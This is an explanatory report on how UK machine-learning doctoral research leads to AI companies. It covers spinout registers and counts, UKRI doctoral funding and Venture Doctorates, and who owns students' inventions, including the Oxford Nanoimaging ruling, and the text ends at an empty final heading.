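# How machine-learning PhD research becomes AI companies in the United Kingdom: universities, public money and talent

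## Spinouts, startups and the size of the UK's AI company sector

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many machine-learning researchers in the United Kingdom trained through a doctorate, three or four years of supervised research at a university, and public money pays for many of those doctorates. Some stay in universities, others take jobs in companies or government, and a few start companies. In 2023 an independent review for the government recommended changes to how universities help to form companies, which led to the first official list of such companies in June 2025.

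A startup is any new company whose founders intend it to grow fast. A spinout is a company founded to exploit research done at a university. The university usually grants the company a licence (permission to use intellectual property that the university still owns) or agrees a shareholding in it. A researcher who leaves a laboratory and builds a company on an unrelated idea has founded a startup but not a spinout. A university's technology transfer office, which may be an internal unit or a subsidiary, protects inventions, licenses them and negotiates spinout terms.

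Those terms often include an equity stake, meaning a share in the ownership of the company. A stake shrinks when the company raises money by issuing new shares to others, which is called dilution. For example, a university with 100 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 10%. If the company issues 250 new shares to an investor, the university owns 100 of 1,250, or 8%. Dilution doesn't necessarily make the university poorer, because 8% of the company with the new money can be worth more than 10% without it.

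The investors are often venture capital funds, which buy shares in many young companies and expect the gains from a few to cover the losses on the rest. A company's first substantial round of investment is called its seed round, and the next, larger one is its Series A. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026), a statistical report with data from the company Dealroom, classes rounds of £1 million to £4 million as seed and rounds of £4 million to £15 million as Series A. Companies use the labels more loosely. For example, Draig Therapeutics, a drug developer from Cardiff University, raised a "Series A" of £107 million in 2025. Only 28.3% of the UK spinouts that raised seed money between 2010 and 2020 went on to a Series A, compared with 27.1% of other British technology startups.

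### The public bodies

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funds most government-backed research and doctoral training. It consists of seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, plus Research England and Innovate UK. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council matters most for machine learning. Research England funds English universities for research and for their work with business. Innovate UK gives grants to companies. In *Investing in Success*, an analysis commissioned by Research England, Ulrichsen (2026) found that 46% of spinouts had received at least one Innovate UK grant.

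The government-owned British Business Bank comes in at a later stage. It invests in venture funds and takes part directly in some deals. Ulrichsen names it among the most important backers of funds that invest early in spinouts.

Until July 2026, UKRI, which includes the research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, came under a separate science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham's new government abolished that department, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (20 July 2026). It gave science to Jonathan Reynolds, along with business and trade, in an enlarged ministry called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, BIST is to support firms from foundational research through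 to scaling up, with closer links to the British Business Bank. It also takes over the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers.

AI policy has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that serves the prime minister. It is now responsible for AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. A different department looks after the science and the companies.

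### Two lists of spinouts

Before 2025, universities reported totals, and private data firms kept lists of companies under their own rules. Research England's *University spin-out register* called the data "patchy", and one or two unusual companies could distort a university's record. The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), part of the education technology body Jisc, replaced the totals with a public register that gives each company's name and registration number, so anyone can look the company up in other datasets.

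HESA's definition, which Research England (2024) reproduced in its plans for the register, covers firms set up primarily to commercialise intellectual property that university staff created. One of three further conditions must hold: the university owns the property under general law or the employment contract, the member of staff has transferred ownership to the university, or the work drew on significant university resources, such as funding or facilities. Intellectual property here includes ideas, data, results, software and know-how, which may exist only in an inventor's memory. That breadth matters for machine learning, where the asset is often code or expertise and there may be no patent.

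This definition does not require the university to hold shares. It is framed around staff, however, and doctoral students are usually not employees. A company based on a student's own work may therefore count as a spinout or not, depending on who owns the work and how the university interprets "significant" resources.

The other widely quoted list is Dealroom's, which the Royal Academy of Engineering uses. Dealroom counts companies that originate in university research, provided the link to the research is clear and foundational. The university may hold equity, have only a right to royalties, or have no formal agreement with the company. Roughly a third of the listed companies have no university shareholder. A company does not qualify merely because a university ran it through an accelerator (a short support programme for startups) or licensed it a technology that was not its core starting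 point.

The two lists barely differ. When Dealroom compared its entries with the register in March 2026, it had less than 5% more companies founded since 2010, and the extra ones were mostly old firms that had never raised finance.

Published totals for UK spinouts range from about 2,000 to more than 2,500, and much of the gap comes from the different dates they cover. Dealroom's total of 2,025 starts in 2010. *New university spin-out register launched* (Dhawan, Plester and Cook) explains that the register includes every spinout founded since the academic year 2012/13, whether or not it survived, and older ones if they were still active in 2023/24. The register launched with 2,269 companies. Ulrichsen and Miller (2025) cleaned the underlying data for *Powering Ideas to Innovation* and kept 2,111 companies.

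HESA's first annual update, on 30 April 2026, brought the total to 2,537, with a further 28 withheld for commercial reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *Slowdown in university spin-out creation ‘wake-up call’ for UK* (2026). The article describes all 2,537 as active, but the total probably includes firms that have closed or been bought, because only 1,695 of 2,307 companies were active in September 2025, according to Research England's *Building on the UK’s first spin-out register*. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) also supports this explanation. It used the April register and found 655 spinouts in digital and technology fields, 29.9% of the total, which implies a total of about 2,190, below the 2,537 reported.

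The same update showed that the number of new spinouts fell every year from a peak of 202 in 2020/21 to 141 in 2024/25. Some of the most recent fall may be due to late reporting. The Data City's *University spinouts*, a guide to the firm's company database, explains that the firm adds spinouts it has found itself to those in the register, mostly companies too young to have appeared there yet.

Counting rules affect the total value of spinouts more than their number, because a few companies account for so much of the value. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company from the University of Bristol now headquartered in the United States, accounts for £5.1 billion of the £49 billion at which Dealroom values all spinouts launched since 2010. Acquisitions can also distort the total. The American genetics company Illumina bought BlueGnome, a 2002 Cambridge spinout, and the register lists Illumina's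 Cambridge subsidiary as the spinout. Dealroom lists BlueGnome but not Illumina, because including the buyer could add a large foreign company's value to the British total.

### AI spinouts

Dealroom lists 187 AI spinouts founded since 2010 that have raised venture capital, with a combined value of £8.4 billion. The only larger field on either measure is biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, with 278 companies worth £20.7 billion.

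The £8.4 billion is the sum of each company's latest valuation. For a private company, that is usually based on the price investors agreed at its last funding round, so it isn't revenue or money anyone has received yet. The AI group also overlaps with other sectors. PolyAI, a Cambridge spinout that makes conversational software for businesses, is clearly an AI company, but Ultromics, an Oxford spinout that uses AI to diagnose heart disease, is also a medical device company. The Academy's sector counts add up to 1,117 companies, although only about 900 spinouts have raised venture capital. Adding the AI figure to the life sciences figure would therefore count some companies twice.

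Spinouts make up 17% of the AI companies in Dealroom's comparison, close to their share in defence (15%) and robotics (14%). The share is 58% in photonics (the technology of light-based devices), 56% in quantum technology, 43% in life sciences and 37% in semiconductors. The Academy attributes the high shares to the specialised equipment and years of laboratory work that companies in those fields need before they have anything to sell. An AI company can more often do without a university's laboratory or licence.

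The 17% is a share of venture-backed "deep tech" companies, though people often quote it as a share of all AI startups. "Deep tech" is the Academy's term for companies that build on fundamental science and engineering and need a lot of capital, time and research. If 187 companies are 17% of the group, the group has about 1,100 members. Ulrichsen and his colleague Miller used another commercial database, PitchBook, and found much lower shares.

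| Analysis | AI companies compared | Share that are spinouts |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Venture-backed deep-tech companies since 2010 | 17% |
| Ulrichsen and Miller | Startups founded 2019–2024 | 6% |
| Ulrichsen | Startups founded 2013–2024 | 5% |
| Ulrichsen and Miller | The 20 startups founded 2013–2024 that raised the most venture capital | 20% |

The gap between 17% and 5% or 6% is most likely due to the breadth of the AI category. A company that puts a new interface on someone else's model may count as an AI startup in one database but not meet the deep-tech test in the other, so both can be right about the companies they include. The last row is encouraging for universities because it suggests that spinouts are over-represented among the AI companies that investors back most heavily. However, the 20% represents only four of twenty companies, so reclassifying one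 would change the figure by five percentage points.

### The government's count of AI companies

The widest count comes from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), led by the consultancy Perspective Economics. It identified 5,862 AI companies active in the UK in 2024, up from 3,170 in 2022 and 3,713 in 2023.

Official industry codes have no category for AI, so the researchers used language models to search company websites, news, social media and official records, and sorted the companies they found into two groups. A dedicated AI company earns its main revenue from its own AI product, service, platform or hardware. A diversified company sells AI as part of a broader business. The study excludes firms that only use AI made by others, although the researchers concede that it has become hard to distinguish using AI from building a product on top of it. They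 counted 3,292 dedicated companies, 56% of the total.

This census covers companies that do AI business in Britain, including foreign companies such as Amazon, IBM, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the companies counted, 70% have fewer than ten employees. The 58% rise in one year should be interpreted with care. The researchers tightened their criteria because so many businesses had begun to mention AI in their marketing, but they still attribute the addition of 165 large firms partly to how companies now describe their products. Revenue from AI grew by £9.7 billion to £23.9 billion, and diversified companies brought in 96% of the increase. Dedicated AI companies, the group a new AI spinout would normally join, earned £4.9 billion in total.

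The 187 venture-backed spinouts equal about 3% of these AI companies, or just under 6% of the dedicated ones. These shares are rough, because they combine two sources and leave out spinouts that never raised venture capital. A separate comparison also suggests that spinouts are a small share of the sector. About 650 of the AI companies in the government's count registered in 2023, the record year. Ulrichsen puts the recent number of new spinouts, in all fields, at 150 to 160 a year. Even if all of those had been AI companies, they would have made up only about a quarter of the 2023 registrations.

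The 2024 count is one edition behind the latest. BIST now runs the UK government's annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, and according to its page for the study, the series extends to 2025.

### Founders whom the spinout share leaves out

A spinout share measures the proportion of companies founded on a university's intellectual property. Many AI founders instead leave university with training, colleagues and knowledge of other laboratories' work. If the university never owned the product, the company is not a spinout, however much its founders relied on their doctoral training.

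Two of the country's best-known AI companies show how much the figures depend on which companies count as spinouts. Darktrace, a cybersecurity company, is one of the government study's examples of British AI, and Synthesia makes software that generates video. Earlier editions of the Academy's report counted Darktrace as a spinout of Cambridge and Synthesia as one of University College London. Dealroom removed both from the 2026 edition after consulting the technology transfer offices, the companies or both, and confirming that they did not meet HESA's criteria. Darktrace had been among the largest exits (company sales or stock market listings) in the previous edition, so removing it lowered the recorded value of British spinouts even though the company itself had not changed.

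HESA counts companies started by students in a separate column. Current and recent students founded 4,687 in 2024/25, about 33 for every new spinout, but the total covers businesses of every kind and gives no figure for AI. The notes to HESA's *Table 4e* (2024), which describe the category as it stood before 2021/22, say that a graduate's business qualified only within two years of graduation. Under that rule, someone who finishes a doctorate in machine learning, works for three years at a technology company and then founds an AI firm based on new ideas appears in neither column. The government's AI study would include the firm and classify it by product, size and region.

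## How public money trains machine-learning PhD students

According to UKRI's statistics, it funded 5,115 of the 29,445 people who began a doctorate in the UK in 2024/25, or 17%. The share was 21% in 2015/16. UKRI is still the country's largest single funder of doctoral research, as the consultancy SQW noted in *Understanding the effect of UKRI stipend levels on UKRI studentships* (2025), and its minimum stipend rates influence what other funders pay.

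UKRI awards training grants to universities rather than paying students directly. The university chooses the students, keeps a fee for each one and pays each a stipend, which is an allowance for living costs. A place funded this way is called a studentship. For 2026/27, the minimum stipend is £21,805 and the standard fee is £5,238, according to UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*. Students in London get at least £23,805, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026). The stipend is not a salary, which affects who owns the student's inventions.

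Public money reaches machine-learning PhD students by two main routes. One is a broad grant that a university can spread over many subjects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council supports about 1,000 studentships a year, some of them in AI, through such grants. The other is a Centre for Doctoral Training, a programme that recruits a group of students each year to work on one theme. UKRI now calls new programmes of this type doctoral focal awards. Nearly all published figures for AI doctorates refer to the centres, so they understate what the state spends on training AI researchers.

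### What a centre pays for

The rules for the current AI centres date from a 2023 competition. Universities and other research organisations applied, and businesses could join a bid only as partners. In its call for proposals, UKRI asked each centre to recruit at least ten students a year for five years, fund each student for four years, and have around 20 to 40 supervisors available.

In a conventional British doctorate, a student works mostly alone with one or two supervisors. Centre students also take assessed courses and learn from others in their year and the years above. Some of the earlier centres put a taught master's year before three years of research, with mixed results. At a UKRI meeting in July 2022, representatives of its first 16 AI centres reported that some students saw the taught year as a top-up to their education rather than the start of a PhD (UKRI, 2023). A few centres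 responded by cutting taught modules and assessing students on research activities such as journal clubs, where a group discusses new papers.

The grant covers stipends, fees, travel, consumables, shared courses and the staff who run the centre. It doesn't cover supervisors' time, buildings or overheads, so a university that wins a centre also takes on costs. The grant also can't be used to buy any item of equipment worth more than £10,000, which is a difficult limit for a field that relies on expensive processors. When an applicant asked how universities should provide the extra computing that AI students need, UKRI (2023) replied that researchers should use existing facilities where possible, and that computing supplied by a university or a company would count as a contribution to the centre.

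### What companies give and get

UKRI set no minimum contribution from industry, and a centre could in principle have had no industrial partner. But the Treasury expected UKRI to attract substantial outside money, and UKRI told applicants that it would work with centres to raise this money over their lifetime. A partner may pay for a studentship, host a placement, help to design a course, or lend data and computing. It can steer some of the research towards its own problems, and it gets to know specialists before they look for jobs.

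Partners of the 2018 centres included AstraZeneca, Google, Rolls-Royce and the NHS. UKRI put the partners' contributions to that round at £78 million, on top of £100 million of public money and £23 million from the universities. That is 78% of the public money, yet UKRI's 2023 guidance for applicants said that earlier centres had typically attracted contributions worth 20% to 40% of its investment. Part of the gap may come from help in kind, such as placements and datasets, whose value has to be estimated. Another part may be promises that partners did not keep. In 2022 the centres' representatives complained that companies made commitments at the start and then did not meet them, and that centres had no way to enforce them.

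Placements were hard to arrange too. Companies and universities had to agree on intellectual property, students did not want to lose momentum in their research, and those from abroad had visa problems. Centres also differed on whether students should keep their stipends during internships.

### Limits on international students

UK and Irish nationals, and people with settled status, pre-settled status or indefinite leave to remain, count as home students if they meet the residency requirements. Everyone else counts as an international student. Since 2021/22, UKRI has let universities offer international students full studentships, but its standard cap is 30% of each year's intake, so a centre that recruits ten UKRI-funded students can include up to three international students. Some research councils set a different limit.

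Fees are a further obstacle to recruiting international students. Universities usually charge them much more than home students, but UKRI (2021) told universities that they could claim only the home fee from the grant. Under the current UKRI terms, the difference may come from any other source, including the student. A university that wants a machine-learning applicant from India or China therefore has to waive the difference, find a sponsor or ask the applicant to pay. International students who bring all their own funding can join a centre's courses without counting towards its minimum intake.

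### From the Hall–Pesenti review to 2026

The AI centres grew out of a 2017 review for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. They thought a shortage of skilled people was holding back the British AI industry, and their recommendations included at least 200 more doctoral places in AI at leading universities. The first 200 students at the centres started in 2019. The government announced 1,000 places over five years, at a cost of £200 million, in *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare and tackle climate*. The £200 million is roughly the sum of the public, partner and university contributions to the 2018 round.

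| Round | New AI centres | Money from UKRI | Contributions from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | £100 million | £78 million from partners, £23 million from universities |
| October 2023 | 12 | £117 million | £110 million or £71 million |
| March 2024 | 5 | £37 million | £31 million |

The two figures for 2023 come from different sources. UKRI reported £110 million in cash and in kind when it named the 12 centres. Six months later Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, put the figure at £71 million in a letter to a House of Lords committee. The higher figure may include the universities' own contributions, which UKRI had listed separately in 2018.

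Donelan expected the 17 new centres to take at least 230 students a year in total. UKRI's statistics group the AI centres with other cross-council programmes, and the whole group had only 148 new students in 2024/25. The comparison is imperfect because the statistics may list the five centres from March 2024 elsewhere, and some new centres planned to start small. The 12 centres from October 2023 are due to take five intakes, the last in 2028/29.

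UKRI's newer awards mainly fund AI as a tool for other sciences. UKRI is putting more than £17 million into eight focal awards for over 150 students, with intakes from 2026. Three, led by Queen Mary University of London, Queen's University Belfast and Oxford, are in AI and data for bioscience, and the other five are in engineering biology. Ten further awards place over 170 doctoral students in industry. In one, Imperial College London and the chemicals company BASF will apply AI to industrial biotechnology.

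### The cost of a student

Donelan's letter gives a total of £217 million for the 2018 and October 2023 rounds, which together should support up to 1,900 students. That is about £114,000 of public money per student, excluding any contribution from partners. The figure will be higher if the centres recruit fewer students.

Funding per student also rose between the rounds. The 2018 centres had £100 million for around 1,000 students, or £100,000 each, which leaves £117 million for the other 900, or £130,000 each. Most of the increase went on stipends and fees. At the minimum rates, four years of both came to about £81,000 for a student who started in 2019/20 and will come to about £105,000 for one who started in 2024/25. For a student starting in 2026/27, the total will be about £113,000 if rates rise as the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels* projects. That would leave almost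 none of the £114,000 average for courses, travel or staff.

A participant at the 2022 meeting predicted this, saying that with a fixed budget and rising prices the number of students would have to fall, and that it was "false optimism" to hope universities could raise the difference elsewhere. The same has happened nationally across all subjects. Between the financial years 2015/16 and 2024/25, UKRI's annual spending on studentships rose by 32% in cash terms, to £465.5 million, while the number of new students it funded fell by 22%. Higher stipends are a large part of the reason, and they were overdue because the minimum had barely moved for years before 2022. UKRI also says that universities, short of money themselves, have been putting less into the centres than they did a decade ago. UKRI now plans to hold new starts at about the 2024/25 level.

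Partners' contributions can bring a centre's total funding to about twice what UKRI provides, or more. Brogan reported in *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* that UKRI gave £7.1 million to Imperial's centre for AI in healthcare, and that industry and the college would bring the total to £20 million.

### From training researchers to training founders

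The Hall–Pesenti review called for more AI specialists for companies to hire. The idea that doctoral students might start companies themselves entered the funding rules later and gradually. At the 2022 meeting, the centres reported that students were "starting to be interested in entrepreneurship" and asked how training could make the most of this interest. The 2023 call listed entrepreneurship and commercialisation among the subjects a centre's courses should cover, along with management, responsible innovation and environmental sustainability.

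UKRI's *Statement of Expectations for Doctoral Training* (2024) sets the general standard for doctoral programmes launched from 2024 onwards. Three medical charities, the British Heart Foundation, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome, also endorsed it. The standard covers professional and career development as well as research skills, and UKRI tells supervisors to encourage students to explore careers in the private, public and charitable sectors. This amounts to little more than a course and some encouragement, and a student could complete a centre's entrepreneurship module without ever speaking to a customer.

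The Venture Doctorates scheme goes much further. The government announced it in the autumn 2025 Budget, and in August 2026 UKRI was inviting bids for £25 million to fund one to three awards. The call, UKRI's *Doctoral focal award*, requires programmes to "move beyond classroom-based commercialisation training" and make a spinout the intended commercial output from the outset. Each award must support at least 50 students, at least 60% of whom must take the full venture programme. Students can receive up to five years of funding, and universities can assess them on a portfolio or an artefact instead of a traditional thesis if the work meets doctoral standards.

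The scheme covers every field in the government's industrial strategy, so AI will get at most part of the money, and possibly none. UKRI expects to support around 100 students, which works out at £250,000 each. That is more than double the average for the AI centres, but the budget also has to cover venture support, management and nearly a decade of inflation. It will not pay for patent applications or registering a company.

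UKRI's final call lets businesses lead bids, provided that a university that can award doctorates joins before the full application. An advance notice, *Doctoral Focal Award*, from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, allowed only research organisations to lead. The timetable also slipped. UKRI scheduled its first assessment panel for the week of 30 November 2026 and expects to announce the winners by early May 2027, with the first students starting in 2027/28.

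The main argument for a venture doctorate is that it gives students time to work on a company. In an ordinary doctorate, that work competes with the thesis and publications, and students usually put the thesis first. In 2022, the AI centres' representatives described students so focused on publishing that they lost enthusiasm for the rest of their training. A venture doctorate sets aside hours for talking to customers and investors, and the stipend gives founders an income while their company has none. UKRI also accepts that most ventures are risky. A student who finds that the idea won't sell can license it, change direction or graduate, and the programme can still count that as progress.

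But commercial aims may narrow research. A student who must have a company in mind from the first year will tend to avoid questions without an obvious customer, including some of the theoretical questions that later products depend on. Investors may also want to keep results confidential, while examiners and other scientists need to see them. UKRI says students should publish in the normal way, balanced against the protection of commercially sensitive information, which leaves each university to decide the hard cases. Machine learning changes quickly, so a product idea that looks good to a selection panel in 2027 may be obsolete before the student finishes in 2031 or 2032. The freedom to change direction will therefore matter more than in, say, drug development.

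It would be wrong to blame much narrowing on a scheme for 100 students when UKRI funds over 5,000 new ones a year.

The AI centres give more reason for concern about training in the foundations of AI. The 2023 call was for the applications and implications of AI, and UKRI directed proposals on its mathematical and computational foundations to a separate competition. The 2018 round had included a centre for foundational AI at University College London, but none of the 12 centres of October 2023 has a comparable theme. Representatives of the earlier centres had warned that students could lose core AI skills in a push for multidisciplinary research "for the sake of it".

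UKRI still funds foundational work. Its list of current programmes, *Doctoral focal award investments*, includes centres for statistics and machine learning at Imperial and for machine learning systems at Edinburgh. The balance between themed and open funding may matter more in the long run. YCEDE, a consortium of Yorkshire universities that works on fair access to doctoral study, understood UKRI's 2024 reforms to mean more money for specialist focal awards and less for the broad grants that let universities choose the subject.

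### Where the graduates go

Edinburgh's centre for biomedical AI, which recruited students from 2019 to 2023, is one of the few AI centres with published percentages for where graduates work. As of autumn 2025, 42% of its graduates worked in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations*. Employers included AstraZeneca, Novartis, Genomics England, the NHS and drug design startups.

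The page gives no headcount, and the group may be very small. Nineteen graduates, split eight, eight, two and one, would produce these percentages. Biomedical AI is also unusual because large pharmaceutical companies and a public health service compete for the same people, so the even split between industry and academia may not hold for students of language models or robotics. The centre for accountable and transparent AI at Bath also reports careers in both sectors, but the summary of its ART-AI annual report for 2024/25 gives no proportions.

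Neither university separates founders from employees, so someone who started a drug design company and someone who joined it would both count under industry. No national evaluation appears to make the distinction either, and there seems to be no published count of how many graduates of the AI centres have founded companies. UKRI's statistics on studentships cover starts, current students and spending, but not what students do afterwards. The register of spinouts lists companies but not their founders' degrees.

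The UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Report* on industry-funded master's degrees in AI also left out student outcomes, partly because the body running the programme did not have to collect data on individual students.

UKRI already has the means to find this out for doctorates. Its terms require students to report their research results for some years after their funding ends, and it requires universities to pass on contact details so that evaluators can reach former students. UKRI could survey graduates of the 2018 centres to find out whether they had founded a company, when, and whether it used their doctoral research. The Venture Doctorates will have to report every year against their own measures of success, but one of UKRI's stated aims, spinouts that survive beyond five years, will be hard to judge before the awards end. The awards last at most nine and a half years, so if a student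 in a fifth intake founds a company on graduating, it will be less than five years old when the award ends.

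## Who owns what a doctoral student creates

Under British law, doctoral students initially own what they invent. A university owns most of the inventions its lecturers and researchers make at work because it employs them. Doctoral students normally receive a stipend and are not its employees, so the university needs another basis for a claim, usually a contract.

Under section 39 of the *Patents Act 1977*, an employee's invention belongs to the employer if it was made in the course of normal or specially assigned duties that could reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. It also belongs to the employer if the employee's duties carry a special obligation to further the employer's interests, as a senior manager's might. *Section 39*, a chapter of the Intellectual Property Office's manual for patent examiners, defines an employee, outside government service, as someone who works under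 a contract of employment. A student on a UKRI studentship usually has no contract of employment. Copyright, which covers software as well as text, follows a similar rule. Employers own what their staff write as part of the job, and other people own what they write themselves.

Students also lack two protections that employees have. An employer can't use a contract to reduce an employee's rights in future inventions, but a university can ask a student to sign away future inventions on terms it couldn't enforce against a lecturer. Employees can also claim compensation for some inventions their employer owns, although Bird & Bird's *UK employee invention laws* (2025) notes that compensation isn't automatic.

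### Contracts, sponsors and supervisors

Students often agree to their university's intellectual property terms when they enrol. According to *Oxford's intellectual property policy*, students accept the university's rules when they take up a place and sign the Student Contract. A company that sponsors a studentship may add its own conditions, including ownership of whatever the student develops.

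A supervisor who helps to devise an invention is a co-inventor, and the university, as the employer, owns the supervisor's share. Under UK patent law, neither co-owner can normally license the patent or sell a share in it without the other's consent. A company would then need agreement from both the student and the university, which is one reason universities ask students to transfer ownership of their share. Supervising the work or being named on the paper does not make someone an inventor, so the long author lists on machine-learning papers do not reliably show who owns an invention.

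Universities gained control of publicly funded inventions only in the 1980s. Until 1985, the state-owned British Technology Group had the first right to exploit inventions from research council grants. The government then ended that right, and universities began to set up their own technology transfer offices. Oxford's technology transfer company dates from 1987, according to Mathys & Squire's *Ownership of academic inventions* (2023). Cambridge left patenting largely to individual researchers until 2005. That year, its academics voted to give the university control of patents and keep other intellectual property for themselves, as Pincock reported in *Cambridge reforms IP rules*.

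### The Oxford Nanoimaging case

In December 2022 the High Court ruled for the first time on whether consumer law protects a student whose contract gives inventions to a university. Oxford University's technology transfer company, Oxford University Innovation, had sued a spinout, Oxford Nanoimaging, for unpaid royalties on licensed intellectual property. The product was the Nanoimager, a compact microscope that shows finer detail than an ordinary light microscope.

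Achillefs Kapanidis, an Oxford professor, conceived the project, and his laboratory built an early prototype. Bo Jing did most of the detailed development. He first worked there as an employed intern, from February to October 2013. The seven-month contract paid £6,000, according to Thorntons' *University Intellectual Property Policies for Student Led Research*. He then began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. He left in 2016 without finishing it, as B4's *University spin-outs, students as consumers and fair terms* reports, and went on to run the company.

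Taylor Wessing's *Is it unfair for a university to own student created IP* (2023) reports that when the company was formed in April 2016, the university took 50% of the shares, and Kapanidis and Jing took 25% each. Each was also entitled to part of the royalties and had received £7,000 by February 2019, when the company stopped paying. By June 2021 it owed more than £700,000, including £124,000 due to Jing.

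The company admitted that it had not paid, but argued that the licence was void for "common mistake", a doctrine that can undo a contract when both sides relied on the same false assumption. Slaughter and May's *Oxford University's IP Policy put under the microscope* calls this defence novel. Both sides had assumed that the university owned the patents. If Jing owned them, the university had licensed something it did not have. The two sides agreed that the court should treat Jing as the sole inventor.

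Jing had been an employee and then a student, so the judge, Daniel Alexander KC, had to answer two questions. Jing made the first of his inventions during his internship, according to the patent attorney's blog Tufty the Cat (2023), and one question was whether section 39 gave the university what he invented then. The company argued that nobody could expect inventions from a junior, badly paid intern with little experience or support. The judge held that pay and rank were irrelevant. He also found that Jing had a master's degree, a year of research experience in Switzerland and help from senior colleagues, as Lubbock and Atherton (2023) explain in *Oxford University Innovation Limited v Oxford Nanoimaging Limited*. Jing's job was to develop a type of microscope that did not yet exist, so it was reasonable to expect an invention, and the university owned what he invented as an intern.

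For the DPhil years, the university relied on Jing's student contract. The company argued that the contract was unfair to him as a consumer and so did not bind him. Under the Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1999, a consumer is someone acting outside their trade, business or profession. A term the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights, to the consumer's detriment.

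The judge held that doctoral students are normally consumers, even if they study to advance a career and someone else pays their fees and stipend. Like undergraduates, they often have money worries and little experience of contracts, and they can't easily change university. This allows other students to challenge the fairness of their own university's terms.

The judge assessed whether Oxford's terms were fair by comparing them with the general law, the terms for an employed postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory, and other universities' policies. Under the general law, Jing would have kept his inventions. Oxford argued that he would still have needed a commercial partner, who would have wanted the rights in return for giving him a stake. The judge found that a postdoctoral employee would have had no better terms. But other leading universities claimed less than Oxford, whose contract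 covered inventions that students made "in the course of or incidentally to" their studies. Those words could have covered a scheduling tool that a student wrote at home to keep track of experiments. "They got it wrong in the drafting and they were over broad," the judge wrote, as quoted in Burges Salmon's *University spin-outs*.

Jing's company still lost. The judge found no evidence that Oxford had ever used the words so broadly, and the microscope was the main purpose of Jing's studies, not something incidental to them. In return for the rights, Jing received a share of the royalties, a quarter of the company, and help with patents and commercial advice. The licence was valid, so the company had to pay the royalties, as well as about £1 million for the other side's legal costs.

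The judge's treatment of the 25% stake is open to criticism because, as Taylor Wessing points out, founders usually receive shares for taking on the work and risk of a new company, not for the original invention. If so, much of what the judge counted as a return for Jing's patents was payment for that work and risk. He also compared only the intellectual property terms of students and postdoctoral staff, and gave no weight to the staff's higher pay and employment rights. Students could argue that they deserve better terms on inventions to compensate, but nobody seems to have made this argument in court.

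In January 2023 the judge refused permission to appeal, for reasons reproduced in IPKat's *Daniel Alexander KC says "no" on indemnity costs, blanket confidentiality orders* (2023). He reasoned that an appeal would cast doubt on the company's right to sell its main product, and that a successful one would cause further disputes over who should repay whom. The company could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, did not know in March 2023 whether it had done so, and no appeal judgment appears to have followed. The ruling is therefore good law, but a higher court could depart from it.

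### Three universities' rules

Oxford had dropped the word "incidentally" from its rules before the dispute with Jing began. Under the university's current statute, students own their work unless an exception applies. The university claims work that a student creates jointly with staff, with university facilities, equipment or funding, or under obligations the university owes to a third party. It also claims what students create while working for it as employees or contractors.

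The exceptions for facilities and funding matter most in machine learning. A student who trains a model on a department's computers has used university equipment, so the university can claim the result unless the terms of access provide otherwise. A UKRI stipend may also count as "funding received from the University", because it reaches the student through the university. If so, the exceptions would cover most funded doctoral students. The judge in the Nanoimaging case thought the funding exception reasonable. He was less sure about the facilities exception, because he could imagine cases where it would be unfair for the university to claim an invention merely because the student had used its equipment.

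Oxford's guidance doesn't match its statute. As of March 2026, the University of Oxford's *Intellectual property* page still told students that the university claims some of what they create "in the course of, or incidentally to, their studies". Oxford University Innovation's *The IP ownership journey* says that the university usually claims none of their work. The statute is the binding text. Any ambiguity in its wording would favour the student, because courts interpret unclear consumer terms in the consumer's favour.

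Cambridge claims less, because its regulations, as amended in 2018, let students own what they create, with exceptions for sponsors and for collaborative work. If a student's contribution is joint with other people's or depends on theirs, the university may require the student either to assign the rights or to put the results in the public domain. A student who assigns them gets the same share of any income as a member of staff, and one who objects can go to an independent referee. Using a Cambridge computer doesn't in itself give the university a claim. According to guidance from the University of Cambridge (2009), sponsorship agreements override the regulations if the student has consented to them, so a student with an industrial sponsor needs to read that agreement first.

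By contrast, under the University of Bradford's *Intellectual property policy*, this third university initially owns research students' intellectual property and may assign it back to them.

| How the student created the work | Oxford | Cambridge | Bradford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the student's own money and computer | Student | Student | University at first |
| Alone, on university computers | University, unless the terms of access differ | Student | University at first |
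| Alone, on a university scholarship | University, unless the terms of funding differ | Student | University at first |
| Jointly with a supervisor | University | University can require assignment | University at first |

A policy like Bradford's may be easier to challenge. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Consumer law advice for higher education providers* (2023) lists a "blanket assignment" of students' intellectual property among the terms that could be open to legal challenge. The regulator wrote its advice with undergraduates in mind, but the Nanoimaging judge found an earlier version persuasive and treated doctoral students much like undergraduates. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has replaced the regulations that applied to Jing but kept the same basic test of fairness. A university that readily returns rights to students would have a better defence than one that keeps everything.

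### What a machine-learning researcher can own

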